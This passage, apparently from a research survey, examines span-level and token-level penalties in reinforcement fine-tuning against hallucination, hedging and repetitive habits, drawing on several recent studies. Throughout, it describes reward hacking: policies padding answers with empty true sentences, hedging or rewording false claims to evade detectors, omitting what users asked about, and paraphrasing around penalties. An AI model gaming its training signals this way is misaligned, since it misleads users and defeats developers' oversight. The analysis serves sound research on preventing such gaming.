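The peak may come at the start of a false passage rather than the end. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) measured how uncertain four models were about each next token in their responses, where people had marked the false or unsupported passages. This uncertainty identified the first token of a false passage with an AUC near 0.8, but it identified later tokens only slightly better than chance. Within single responses, the result for the first token varied widely.

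A plausible reason is that a model is uncertain when it picks a false name but confident about completing the name once it has begun. As in a repetition loop, a reinforcement penalty then has little effect on the tokens the model was nearly certain to write. If the first token of the name had probability 0.3 and the next 0.95, the same penalty lowers the first token's logit 14 times as much as the second's.

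### Scoring each sentence of the reasoning

A model can reach a correct answer through false reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* studies this in small reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The models answered questions from a given passage. In one test, the passage supported 67% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers, but it supported every sentence of the reasoning in only 6% of responses. GRPO training that rewarded only correct answers made the answers more faithful to the passage but the reasoning less faithful.

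The false steps also caused errors elsewhere. The researchers took responses with correct answers but false reasoning and had a larger model write new questions that depended on the false step. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unsupported answers to 59% of these questions, which were deliberately difficult because the researchers kept the worst of five for each case.

The method scores each sentence of the reasoning separately. If the final answer is wrong, every token in the reasoning gets −1. If the answer is right, tokens get +1 in sentences the passage supports and −1 in the others. Training then subtracts the average reward of all tokens in the group. With an average of 0.2, tokens in a supported sentence get an advantage of +0.8 and those in an unsupported one get −1.2. This is span-only placement, so it doesn't penalize a sentence for leading to a false one later.

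With this reward, the policy began to write sentences that were true but did not bring the reasoning closer to an answer, and each one earned +1. The researchers responded by adding an information-gain penalty. A supported sentence now counts as a restatement if its similarity to any earlier sentence is above 0.9, and it loses 0.2 for each restatement so far, including itself. The first restatement earns 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth and all later ones nothing. A sentence that is new, true and irrelevant still earns the full +1.

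When the detector flags a sentence, the method also cuts the reasoning just before it and has the policy write a new continuation. Both versions go into the same GRPO group, so training can compare two continuations of the same beginning. With the smallest DeepSeek model, the new version scored higher than the original 83% of the time, though 61% of the new versions still contained an unsupported sentence.

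The table shows that model's average results, in percent, on five sets of questions. Accuracy here measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

| Training | Answers the passage supports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 77.3 | 38.7 |
| FSPO, an earlier method that averages step scores | 69.5 | 54.2 |
| Sentence scores without new continuations | 67.2 | 54.3 |
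| Full method without information-gain penalty | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| Full method | 79.8 | 62.3 |

The sentence scores did not produce most of this gain. Without the new continuations, training with these scores barely changed the share of supported answers. They also did about as well as FSPO, which averages step scores instead of penalizing each false step where it occurs. The two methods differ in other ways, and removing the continuations may also have reduced the number of answers per question. Still, this comparison provides no evidence that placing the scores on single sentences helped. The information-gain penalty added one to two points.

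The full method did improve the reasoning. A different judge model found that the share of unsupported sentences in correct answers to questions about news articles fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Padding with true sentences could produce such a drop, so the researchers also checked only the sentences that affected the answer most, where the share fell from 19.3% to 5.0%.

### Rewarding a correction instead of penalizing the claim

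Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, also use probes to find false claims, but their reward applies to what the policy writes afterwards. They trained Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, in three steps:

1. One probe marks where each factual claim in a long answer begins and ends, and a second estimates whether it is false.
2. If the second probe flags a claim, the software asks the policy in a separate context to keep, retract or correct it, and to write the retraction or correction.
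3. A third or fourth probe, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimates whether this resolved the problem. The reward is that estimate multiplied by two scores from a judge model, for legibility and for staying on topic.

The finished system produced 58% fewer unresolved false claims than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the policy making fewer false claims in its ordinary answers. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections partway through an answer, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The remaining 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

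Much of the improvement needed the detector but not the training, because the original model with the same probes and inserted corrections did about as well as the trained policy without insertion, which reached 31%. The 10 points suggest that a policy can become somewhat more truthful by learning to correct itself. But even they are not evidence about span-level penalties, since no reward or penalty ever applied to the flagged words.

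The trained policy made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original model (63.4 versus 63.6 on average), so the gain did not come from making fewer claims. With inserted corrections, the number fell to 59.1. The detector caught only 56% of the false claims, and the policy failed to fix or retract 42% of those. Gemini 2.5 Pro provided both the labels for training the probes and the final grades, so errors it tends to miss would not show up in the results.

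The probes were much cheaper than a judge model with web search. Prasad and colleagues spent about \$3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini would have cost \$344,000. A developer who wanted to penalize false claims directly would also need a cheap detector. That would be a harder test of the probes, because the policy could avoid the penalty by wording false claims in ways the probes missed. In this study, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy could not raise its reward by changing its own activations. Prasad and colleagues think longer training could plausibly change how well this works.

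### When the policy learns to hedge

A policy can avoid a penalty for a false claim by getting the fact right, leaving the claim out, or hedging it. Hedging is often the easiest to learn. To hedge "is safe for two weeks", the policy only has to change "is" to "may be", while finding the right number may take knowledge it doesn't have. If the detector accepts the hedged version, the penalty no longer trains the policy to correct the number.

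Suppose a false assertion costs 0.6, a hedged claim never incurs this penalty, and hedging lowers the overall reward by $h$. A policy that is right with probability $p$ loses $0.6(1-p)$ on average by asserting the claim, so hedging pays when

$$p<1-\frac{h}{0.6}$$

If $h$ is 0.06, the policy should hedge claims it is less than 90% sure of, which is reasonable. If hedging carries no penalty, the policy should hedge everything it isn't completely certain of, including advice that is almost always right. The user then can't tell the doubtful claims from the sound ones.

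The position of the penalty affects which repair the policy learns. A penalty on "guaranteed" alone, with no effect on later words, teaches the policy to choose a milder word but leaves "two weeks" as likely as before. If only "two weeks" is penalized, the policy shifts towards other numbers and keeps "guaranteed". Penalizing "guaranteed" alone is also difficult to do correctly, because the word's strength depends on what follows, and "guaranteed to go off eventually" would be fine. A detector has to read the whole claim to judge the word, so by the rule described earlier the penalty belongs at the end of the claim. It then counts against both the word and the number, and the policy has to learn from many samples which of them matters.

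ClaimDiff-RL shows how a whole-response score can encourage a policy to leave claims out. The researchers used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter captioning model on 10,000 images, with eight captions per image. In two versions, the judge gave the whole caption a score from 0 to 10. In the others, software calculated the score from the judge's list of errors. Everything else stayed the same, and every version produced a single number per caption, so the comparison tests the detector, not the placement of penalties.

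With the overall scores, the reward rose quickly while the captions became much shorter, with fewer false claims but more omissions. On a separate test of describing how many objects an image contains, the model scored 44.1 before reinforcement and 31.1 after training with an overall score from a judge that had no reference caption. Training on the list of errors, in the version that compares the policy's errors with those in the reference caption, raised the score to 49.8. Short captions were a natural result of the overall scores because the judges had instructions to penalize false claims more than omissions, and a judge without a reference caption also detects fewer omissions.

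The researchers could then shift the balance by changing the penalty sizes. Their judge rates false claims as most severe, followed by omissions and then faults of style.

| Weights for style, omissions and false claims | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Each increase in the penalty removed some false claims and added some omissions. This is the trade-off to expect from the threshold described earlier, because a larger penalty for false claims raises the confidence the policy needs before it mentions a detail.

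To discourage hedging, the researchers told the judge to count a vague claim as an error when the image is clear. They also added a separate penalty:

$$R\leftarrow R\cdot e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\;n-n_{\text{free}})}$$

where $n$ is the number of hedges in the caption and $n_{\text{free}}$ is a free quota of one per 90 words. A program counts phrases such as "possibly", "appears", "hard to tell" and "red or orange". A caption of 270 words with eight hedges exceeds its quota by five, so it keeps only 61% of its reward.

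Hedging expressions made up 1.75% of the words without this penalty and 0.89% with it. False claims went from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts from 0.76 to 0.80, so the policy became more definite without becoming noticeably less accurate. This is encouraging, but the test had only 160 images. The program also doesn't distinguish honest uncertainty from evasion. It counts "about 20 people" as a hedge even when nobody could count the crowd exactly, which is one reason for the free quota.

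This penalty discourages hedging, so it works in the opposite direction from a penalty on certainty. None of these three training studies isolates the effect of penalizing wording that expresses certainty. A study that did would need a detector that flags "guaranteed" or "certainly" only when the evidence is too weak to support them, and a comparison run that penalizes false claims regardless of wording. It would also need to measure accuracy and needless hedging, since a policy could satisfy the detector by writing "may" in every sentence.

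### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Calibration offers a way to penalize overconfidence and needless hedging together. A model is calibrated if, among the claims it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are true. Suppose the policy attaches a confidence $c$ to each claim, and $y$ is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if not. A reward that encourages honest confidence is

$$r=y-(c-y)^2$$

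The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. If a claim has a 0.6 probability of being true, stating 0.6 earns an average reward of 0.36. Stating 0.95 earns 0.24 and stating 0.3 earns 0.27, so overconfidence and excessive caution both reduce the reward.

A policy that reports its true confidence $p$ receives an average reward of $p^2$, which is never below zero, so it should still guess the birthday that it is 30% sure of and attach the 30%. The deduction that Kalai and colleagues proposed instead affects whether the policy answers at all. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* mentions an earlier method of each kind. TruthRL uses a reward with three values to encourage models to abstain when they are unsure. If the values are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when confidence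 is above 50%. LoVeC trains models to give a confidence score for each sentence, which would show the user which part of a long answer to doubt.

A fixed deduction for wrong answers trains a model to use one confidence threshold for answering, but a doctor and a quiz player need different thresholds. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the prompt and telling the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. One model can then suit both users, and a developer can test it by comparing its error rates at different thresholds. Their proposal is for benchmarks, but developers could use the same instruction with a training reward.

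People rarely state their confidence as a number in ordinary prose. Kalai and colleagues note that it would be unnatural to write "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." A developer could instead assign a probability to each expression, for instance 1.0 to "guaranteed" and 0.7 to "probably". For a claim that is true 99% of the time, the squared term then averages 0.01 with "guaranteed" and 0.09 with "probably", so it would penalize needless hedging without a limit on the number of hedges. But the result would depend on the chosen probabilities, and people don't all read "probably" in the same way.

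Calibration rewards also need a detector to decide whether each claim is true, so they inherit all the errors of the detectors described above. They can't deal with unearned praise, because there is no agreed answer on whether a plan is "brilliant" to compare with a stated confidence, and a policy can flatter its users without making false claims. A detector for unearned praise would have to compare the strength of the praise with the reasons given for it, which requires a judge that has good taste and is well informed.

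## New loopholes that local penalties create

A policy can raise its local scores without improving its answer. In earlier examples, it wrote true but empty sentences that each earned a point, or hedged doubtful claims so that a detector missed them. Local scoring makes some of this gaming easier because the policy controls how many spans it writes and where each one begins and ends.

The loopholes depend largely on whether the developer rewards good spans or only penalizes bad ones. A model can raise its score by writing extra clean spans only if those spans earn points. Most experiments on gaming local scores rewarded good steps, so they provide only indirect evidence about span-level penalties.

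### Filler, length, omission and rewording

The rice answer has four sound sentences and one false promise. If each sound sentence scores 1 and each false one scores −1, the answer's total is 3. Correcting the promise would raise the total to 5, but leaving the false promise in and adding three harmless remarks, such as "Rice is a staple in many countries", would raise it to 6. If sound sentences score 0 and false ones −0.6, the total is −0.6 with or without the remarks, so filler doesn't raise the score.

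A poorly chosen baseline can reward filler again even when the developer uses only penalties. Suppose the other answers in the group average −0.12 per sentence, and the software subtracts that average from each sentence's score before adding up the scores. Each sentence then gains 0.12, so an answer with the false promise totals −0.6 + 0.6 = 0 if it has five sentences and −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6 if it has ten. Subtracting a single baseline from the whole answer's total avoids this.

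Averaging a penalty over tokens gives the model an incentive to write longer answers. If the detector gives −1 to each of the 12 tokens in the false promise, a 60-token answer averages −0.2. Padding it to 120 tokens halves the penalty to −0.1 without removing the promise. The training loss may also average over tokens, which is easier to overlook. The original GRPO divides each answer's update by the answer's length, so a flagged token counts half as much in an answer twice as long. Some versions instead divide by the number of tokens in the whole group, so padding one of eight 60-token answers to 120 tokens weakens its penalty by only 11%. Dividing by a fixed number, such as the maximum length, removes the effect.

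The risk of a penalty can make a policy leave out the main point of an answer, not just minor advice as in the earlier example. Suppose the user mainly wants to know how long the rice will keep, and the policy gets this right 80% of the time. The detector flags every wrong version and 10% of the right ones, so the sentence has a 28% chance of a 0.6 penalty, an expected loss of 0.168. If the overall reward gives only 0.1 for including the sentence, the policy scores higher on average by omitting what the user asked about. Without any overall reward, an empty answer would tie for the highest score, since it contains nothing to flag.

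Finally, the policy can reword a fault so that the detector is less likely to flag it. Suppose the penalty is 0.6, and the detector flags "guaranteed to stay safe for two weeks" 90% of the time but "keeps perfectly well for a fortnight" only 20% of the time. The rewording cuts the expected penalty from 0.54 to 0.12, and the user gets the same bad advice. A correct sentence that the detector wrongly flags 5% of the time would have an expected penalty of only 0.03, but writing it requires accurate information about how long rice keeps, while the rewording requires only a synonym. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy et al., 2025) reports that penalizing banned strings led a model to use substitutes. Applying the penalty to the whole response wouldn't close this loophole, because the detector would still usually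 miss the reworded claim.

### Partial credit for wrong answers

In *WorkForceAgent-R1*, Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained models to do office tasks on websites, such as filling in forms and sorting lists. At each step, the model reads a page and writes an action. Their reward gave 0.1 for the right format, plus 1 if the action exactly matched the correct one, or 0.1 if only the type of action was right, such as when the model clicked the wrong button. They compared this fairly sparse reward with two denser ones. A fully dense reward gave partial credit for any text similar to the correct action, and a mixed one gave partial credit only for the details, such as which button to click.

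With the fully dense reward, the average score quickly reached about 0.6 and then swung widely, while the responses shrank to almost nothing. The model kept repeating the most common action in its prompts, a click on one particular element. A wrong click still earned reward because most of its characters matched the correct action. For example, click('a324') matches 10 of the 13 characters in click('a187'). With the mixed reward, the model kept writing actions endlessly after the marker that should have ended its answer. Training with the sparse reward stayed stable and gave the best results.

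The sparse reward also subtracts 0.9 for any text after the end marker. A correct action with trailing text therefore earns 0.2, the same as a clean answer that gets only the action type right. But the comparison varied the credit for matching the correct action, so it isn't evidence about this penalty. All three rewards also went to the whole response, so the collapse is evidence about what the reward measured, not where it was applied.

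Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-SQL*, compared sparse and dense rewards for a model that answers questions from a database. The model first selects the columns it needs, then writes a query using only those columns. With the sparse reward, a selection earns credit only if it exactly matches the set of columns that the model's successful queries have used most often. The dense reward is

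$$r=\text{coverage}-0.5\times\text{noise}$$

To measure coverage, the software calculates what share of each previously successful set of columns the selection includes, and takes the highest share. Noise is the share of selected columns that no successful query has used.

This formula has several of the loopholes described above. If the only successful set has four columns, selecting three of them scores 0.75, even though the query may be impossible without the fourth. Because noise is an average, one useless column lowers the score by 0.25 in a selection of two but by only 0.05 in a selection of ten. And if two different sets have worked, selecting every column from both sets scores the full 1.

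On BIRD, a test with large and messy databases, the model answered 63.6% of questions correctly before reinforcement learning, 65.3% after training with the sparse reward and 62.1% after training with the dense reward. The dense reward slightly improved column selection, but less than the sparse reward did. When a separate, fixed model wrote queries from the selected columns, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.3% with the dense reward and to 64.2% with the sparse reward.

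Chen and colleagues say only that the dense reward "may" have led to reward hacking, and they suggest that the size of its gradients could explain the loss in accuracy instead. Both tasks share one network, and for much of training the dense reward produced gradients about twice as large for column selection as for query writing.

Partial credit can also be necessary. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. Rewarding only the exact quotation worked for a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time, but failed for one that produced it about 0.5% of the time and so almost never earned the reward. They report that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach a model behaviour it almost never shows at first.

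Their dense reward counts the edits needed to turn the output into the quotation, so it is similar to the text-similarity reward that failed for the web agent. It probably worked here because the quotation stays the same throughout training, so getting closer to it leads to the right answer. A web agent's correct action changes from page to page, and one common action can partly match the correct one on many pages.

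### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

The clearest evidence on filler comes from Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*. They trained models on mathematics problems with a reward model that scores every step of a solution and had itself learned from people's judgments of individual steps. The usual method gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones. Their alternative uses the lowest score:

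$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Here $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, $n$ is the number of steps and $w$ is the worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get zero. The software approximates this by multiplying each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, then adding up the results as usual.

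One training example shows why the sum fails. The first three of the solution's nine steps describe a plan, and the other six carry it out and get the wrong answer. With the sum, the planning steps get credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps get negative credits, down to −1.24. Training would therefore make the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely. With a mild version of the minimum, all nine credits are negative, and the most negative, −0.32, falls on the first wrong step. The training runs used a sharper version, which would put about 82% of the weight on this example's worst step.

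With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before reinforcement fine-tuning. With the minimum, it averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from a reward that checked only final answers, and it needed only about 30% as many updates as with that reward to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

These scores come from the best saved version of each model, and training with the minimum also failed later. After about 270 updates, the step scores rose sharply while correct answers became rarer. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text so far, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone.

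Scoring an answer by its lowest step score may encourage short answers. If each step has a 95% chance of a good score, a one-step answer avoids a bad score 95% of the time and a ten-step answer only 60% of the time.

The experiment used the same detector for both methods, but the methods differ in the size of the credits as well as in how they combine the scores. A sum can grow with every step, while a minimum stays within the range of a single score, so some of the collapse may be due to the size of the credits.

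Using the minimum score closes the filler loophole in the rice answer, since the three extra remarks leave the worst score unchanged. A developer who gives clean sentences 0 doesn't have this loophole, and using the minimum would create a new one, because a second falsehood would add no penalty, as with the yes-or-no penalty described earlier. The minimum therefore suits systems that reward good spans, while a plain sum is better for systems that only penalize bad ones.

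Cheng and colleagues also saw a model change the number of steps to suit the scoring. In one version, the software subtracted the average step score from every step's score, so a solution with more steps lost more. The software used blank lines to separate steps, so the model learned to leave none and write the whole solution as one enormous step. Penalties can produce a similar result. If each flagged sentence carries a penalty of 0.6, two false sentences carry a total penalty of 1.2, but joining them with "and" reduces it to 0.6.

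Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems, while keeping the step scores for all of them, helped the minimum method, which reached 53.3% and stayed stable for longer. With the sum method, training still collapsed after 25 updates.

### Stacked penalties and loops

The same mixture failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores on another model. After 361 updates, some long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then gave such solutions a reward of 0 instead of 1. The model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition detector missed because it matched only identical text. This change removed the reward for the whole response, but a local penalty using the same detector would have missed the synonyms too.

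Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, describe a model that reacted badly to several penalties at once. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write Bluesky posts about news articles. A post's reward was usually between 0.1 and 0.8, depending on how closely it resembled successful posts by real users. They deducted 0.2 to 0.3 for copying the prompt, 0.15 to 0.2 for repetition, 0.2 each for certain fixed patterns and empty replies, and 0.1 for lack of variety.

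These deductions could apply together, so a post worth 0.4 that incurred the penalties for repetition, patterns and lack of variety could end at −0.1. The model first echoed its prompt, then the standing instructions used in training, and then other familiar text. In an earlier run of 347 updates, the posts were varied until about update 80. After update 100, all eight posts in a batch were identical and contained only a title and a link.

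Krishnan and Evans say that the model treated identical posts as safe because they produced no gradient. That explains why the model kept writing identical posts, since equal rewards give every post an advantage of zero, but not how it began writing them. Their account of the penalties is more plausible, because a bare title gives a detector little to flag.

They cut the penalties by 60 to 75% and recommend keeping the largest possible total below half of a typical reward. But they give 0.85 as both the harmful total and the maximum after the cut, and 0.85 breaks their own rule. They also never tested a change in penalty size alone, and each penalty applied to the whole post. This one small report about a very small model illustrates how avoiding penalties can crowd out useful writing, but it can't show how large a penalty is too large.

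Krishnan and Evans penalized similar posts within a batch, which stopped the identical titles, but the model then began to repeat phrases inside each post. They added a further penalty when more than 30% of a post's three- or four-word phrases were repeats, and they report that this worked. The experiments of Yeo and colleagues described earlier provide stronger support for explicit loop penalties. However, the evidence from Cheng and colleagues suggests that a penalty for exact copies may only teach the policy to paraphrase.

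### Tying local credit to the outcome

Another remedy makes the meaning of a local score depend on whether the answer was right. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ERPO*, use this to train models on mathematics. Leaving out some rescaling, the credit of token $t$ is

$$A+0.2\,W_t\,\mathrm{sgn}(A)\,s_t$$

where $A$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole answer and $\mathrm{sgn}(A)$ is +1 or −1, depending on its sign. The local score $s_t$ is high when training has made the token much more likely than it was in the original model, compared with tokens at a similar point in other answers. The weight $W_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger where the model was unsure what to write next.

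If $W_t$ is 0.8 and $s_t$ is 1.5, the local part is worth 0.24. The token then gets 1.24 in an answer with an advantage of 1, and −1.24 in an answer with an advantage of −1. If the local part weren't multiplied by the sign of the advantage, the token would get −0.76 in the second case, so a high local score would reduce the penalty on a token that helped produce a wrong answer.

With 7 billion parameters, Yu and colleagues' method averaged 20.7% accuracy on four sets of competition problems, against 19.4% for plain GRPO. With 3 billion, it averaged 14.1% against 12.2%. Yu and colleagues didn't test the sign separately from the other changes, and they didn't measure reward hacking. They argue that their method prevents hacking because the credits in each group sum to zero, so one token's credit can rise only if the credit of others falls. But the ordinary advantages in GRPO also sum to zero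 across a group, and Zhuang and colleagues' web agent still gamed its dense reward under GRPO.

The formula also can't be used directly for penalties. Suppose an answer has an advantage of −1, $W_t$ is 1 throughout, and a detector gives the false promise a local score of −1 and the sound sentences +1. The two minus signs cancel, so the false promise gets −0.8 while the sound sentences get −1.2, and training would discourage the sound sentences more than the false promise. A safer rule gives local bonuses only when the answer is right and applies local penalties in every case.

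*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* uses a rule close to this one, but its policy still earned reward by adding empty sentences to correct answers. Tying local scores to the outcome can stop them from making up for a wrong answer, but it doesn't prevent this padding.

### A floor under the total reward

To avoid very low scores, a developer might set the total reward to zero whenever penalties would make it negative. This creates another loophole. The table shows the effect on an answer with an overall reward of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.6 for each false sentence.

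| False sentences | Reward without a floor | Reward with a floor at 0 | Cost of the last falsehood with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |

Falsehoods after the second don't lower the score any further. If a GRPO group contains answers with two, three, four and five falsehoods, all four score 0, so the policy gets no signal that two are better than five.

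The floor can even make it worthwhile to add a falsehood that will probably be flagged. Suppose an answer already has two falsehoods, and a third would add 0.3 to the overall reward but has an 80% chance of being flagged. Without the floor, including the third lowers the expected reward by 0.18. With the floor, the reward stays at 0 if the detector flags the sentence and rises to 0.1 if it doesn't, so including it raises the expected reward by 0.02.

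The database experiment by Chen and colleagues contains a mild version of this problem. A correct query loses up to 0.5 as the output grows from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but a wrong query scores 0 whatever its length. The researchers chose this so that the model could not gain by writing short wrong queries, but it also means that wrong queries receive no penalty for extra length. The average output still shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 930 during reinforcement fine-tuning, presumably because enough queries were correct for the length penalty to work. A floor of zero is riskier when the penalized fault matters more than length, and when the policy commits it so often that most answers already score zero.

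Penalties that multiply the reward have a weaker form of the same problem. ClaimDiff-RL's hedging penalty cuts the remaining reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond the free quota. If the reward starts at 1, the first extra hedge lowers it by 0.095 and the twentieth by only 0.014. The developer can avoid both problems by letting the total go negative, or by applying the floor only to the overall reward and then subtracting a separate penalty from the tokens of every flagged span.

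## Whether local penalties curb gaming of the overall reward

A policy can game a span-level penalty, but the penalty may still be useful if it reduces gaming of the overall reward. Testing whether it does requires an overall reward with a known flaw, so that a policy trained without penalties scores high but gives poor answers. The experimenter would then train the same model several times with the same detector and the same total penalty per response, changing only which tokens receive the penalty. For each run, the experimenter would measure the gap between the overall reward and a measure of quality not used in training, then compare the gaps.

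A penalty can also reduce hacking just by slowing training, because a policy learns fewer hacks when it learns less overall. Experimenters should therefore compare the quality of policies trained with and without the penalty at the same overall reward, as well as after the same number of updates. The quality measure must also catch faults that the detector misses, or a policy that has learned to hide a fault will score as well as one that has stopped committing it.

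Theory alone doesn't establish whether local penalties reduce reward hacking. If the total penalty is the same, applying it to the whole response or at the end of a span favours the same best policy, so the placement could only affect how training proceeds. A local penalty might suppress a hack before the policy comes to rely on it, but its more precise signal about what the detector flags could also help the policy learn to evade the detector.

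The toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues kept the detector and the total constant, but used the same classifier for training and grading. DeLoop's comparison of penalties for looping agents changed where the penalty applied, but its researchers didn't report the penalty sizes. Two newer studies measure reward hacking directly, and a third argues that whole-response rewards make hacking more likely, but none of the three compares local penalties with whole-response penalties. The first two apply every penalty to the whole response, and the third divides up an ordinary reward without penalizing flagged faults.

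### Penalties written during training

Some bad habits, like ChatGPT's goblins, become a problem only across many responses. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, present a method for such habits called Dynalize. It works alongside a reward model trained on people's preferences:

1. Every five updates, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts, together with their reward-model scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that scored above average for their prompt.
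2. If a habit appears in responses to at least two prompts, the model writes a penalty, which is a short description that a judge can check on a single response. A second pass discards the penalty if an active one already covers the same habit.
3. A smaller model judges every training response against all active penalties, and the software deducts 0.5 for each one that applies.
4. The software retires a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

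The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore

$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-0.5\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the judge finds habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. The deduction lowers the score of the whole response, and every token gets the same advantage, even when the penalty describes something as local as the first word. The software deducts 0.5 once per habit, however often the habit occurs in the response. It subtracts the group's average score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each deduction keeps its size.

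Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 updates on two tasks. In the first, it wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the second, it wrote short stories, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences. They measured quality independently with MindEval, which rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100.

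In the table, "late" means the average over checkpoints from updates 150 to 200.

| Measure | Reward model only | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| MindEval, late | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Counselling reward-model score, late | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| EQ-Bench, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| EQ-Bench, late | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Story reward-model score, late | 12.19 | 10.93 |

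Dynalize narrowed the gap between reward-model and benchmark scores. In both tasks, training on the reward model alone produced a higher reward-model score but a lower benchmark score. Stopping ordinary training early could achieve more than half of Dynalize's late benchmark gain over ordinary training, since the best ordinary checkpoint scored 3.69 on MindEval and 58.9 on EQ-Bench. But finding that checkpoint requires a good benchmark, and Dynalize's late scores were still higher.

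About half of the late gain on MindEval came from one of its five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. That score rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. The penalties mostly described formulaic habits like the ones this criterion rates.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, and it also played the patients and graded the conversations in MindEval. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models grade the same conversations, though GLM 5.2 still played every patient. Dynalize's late advantage was 0.46 and 0.64 under these graders, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. The researchers report no repeat runs with different random seeds, and they used the same deduction of 0.5 for two reward models whose scores have very different scales. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the best penalty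 size.

### Why a whole-response penalty can remove one word

When training used only the reward model, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty that explicitly covered this opening took effect. In the other task, the policy trained without penalties eventually used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt.

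A penalty deducted from the whole reply's reward can still target a single word. Suppose the policy writes 16 replies to one patient, and eight begin with "Okay". The reward model gives those eight 1.1 on average and the others 1.0, so without a penalty, training slightly favours "Okay". A penalty of 0.5 lowers the first average to 0.6, so the advantages are −0.2 for the "Okay" replies and +0.2 for the others. Every token in the "Okay" replies gets −0.2, including any good questions, but good questions also appear in the other replies, where they get +0.2. Over many groups, the updates to good questions largely cancel out, while "Okay" at the start always gets the negative one.

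The policy wrote about 102,000 replies during training, enough for such averaging. A penalty on "Okay" alone would probably have removed the habit with fewer samples. Local penalties should help more with a fault that appears in one reply in a thousand, because training has few examples of it to average over.

At the end of training, more than 90% of the replies from the policy trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20 habits that Dynalize had identified in counselling. Those replies showed more than four habits on average, while Dynalize's replies showed fewer than two. The most common habits never quite disappeared. Five of the 20 penalties describe forms of unrequested explanation, and the software added them at updates 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. The policy may have kept producing new versions of the same habit, or the check for duplicates may have missed overlapping penalties.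 If the check missed them, one unrequested explanation could draw penalties totalling as much as 2.5.

Baldo and colleagues tried retraining the reward model as an alternative to penalizing these habits. They added about 15,000 pairs of replies from the training runs to the original training set of roughly 30,000 pairs. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and had a reward-model score in the top quarter, while the other reply triggered at least one penalty. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on held-out comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%).

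Training on the new reward model alone led to the same pattern, in which MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. With the new reward model, Dynalize found mostly different habits. This suggests that a fixed list of banned phrases would not be enough, wherever the penalty is applied. Penalizing "Okay" removes one way to earn undeserved reward, but others still score well under the flawed reward model.

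The penalties also worked when they were spread over more text. In another experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and all the replies shared one advantage. The software deducted 0.5 once for each habit that appeared anywhere in those replies. MindEval scores again fell late in training without penalties and stayed high with them.

Dynalize's results therefore support using a detector that adapts as the policy changes, but they don't show that local penalties work better, because no run applied the 0.5 penalty only to the flagged words.

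### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

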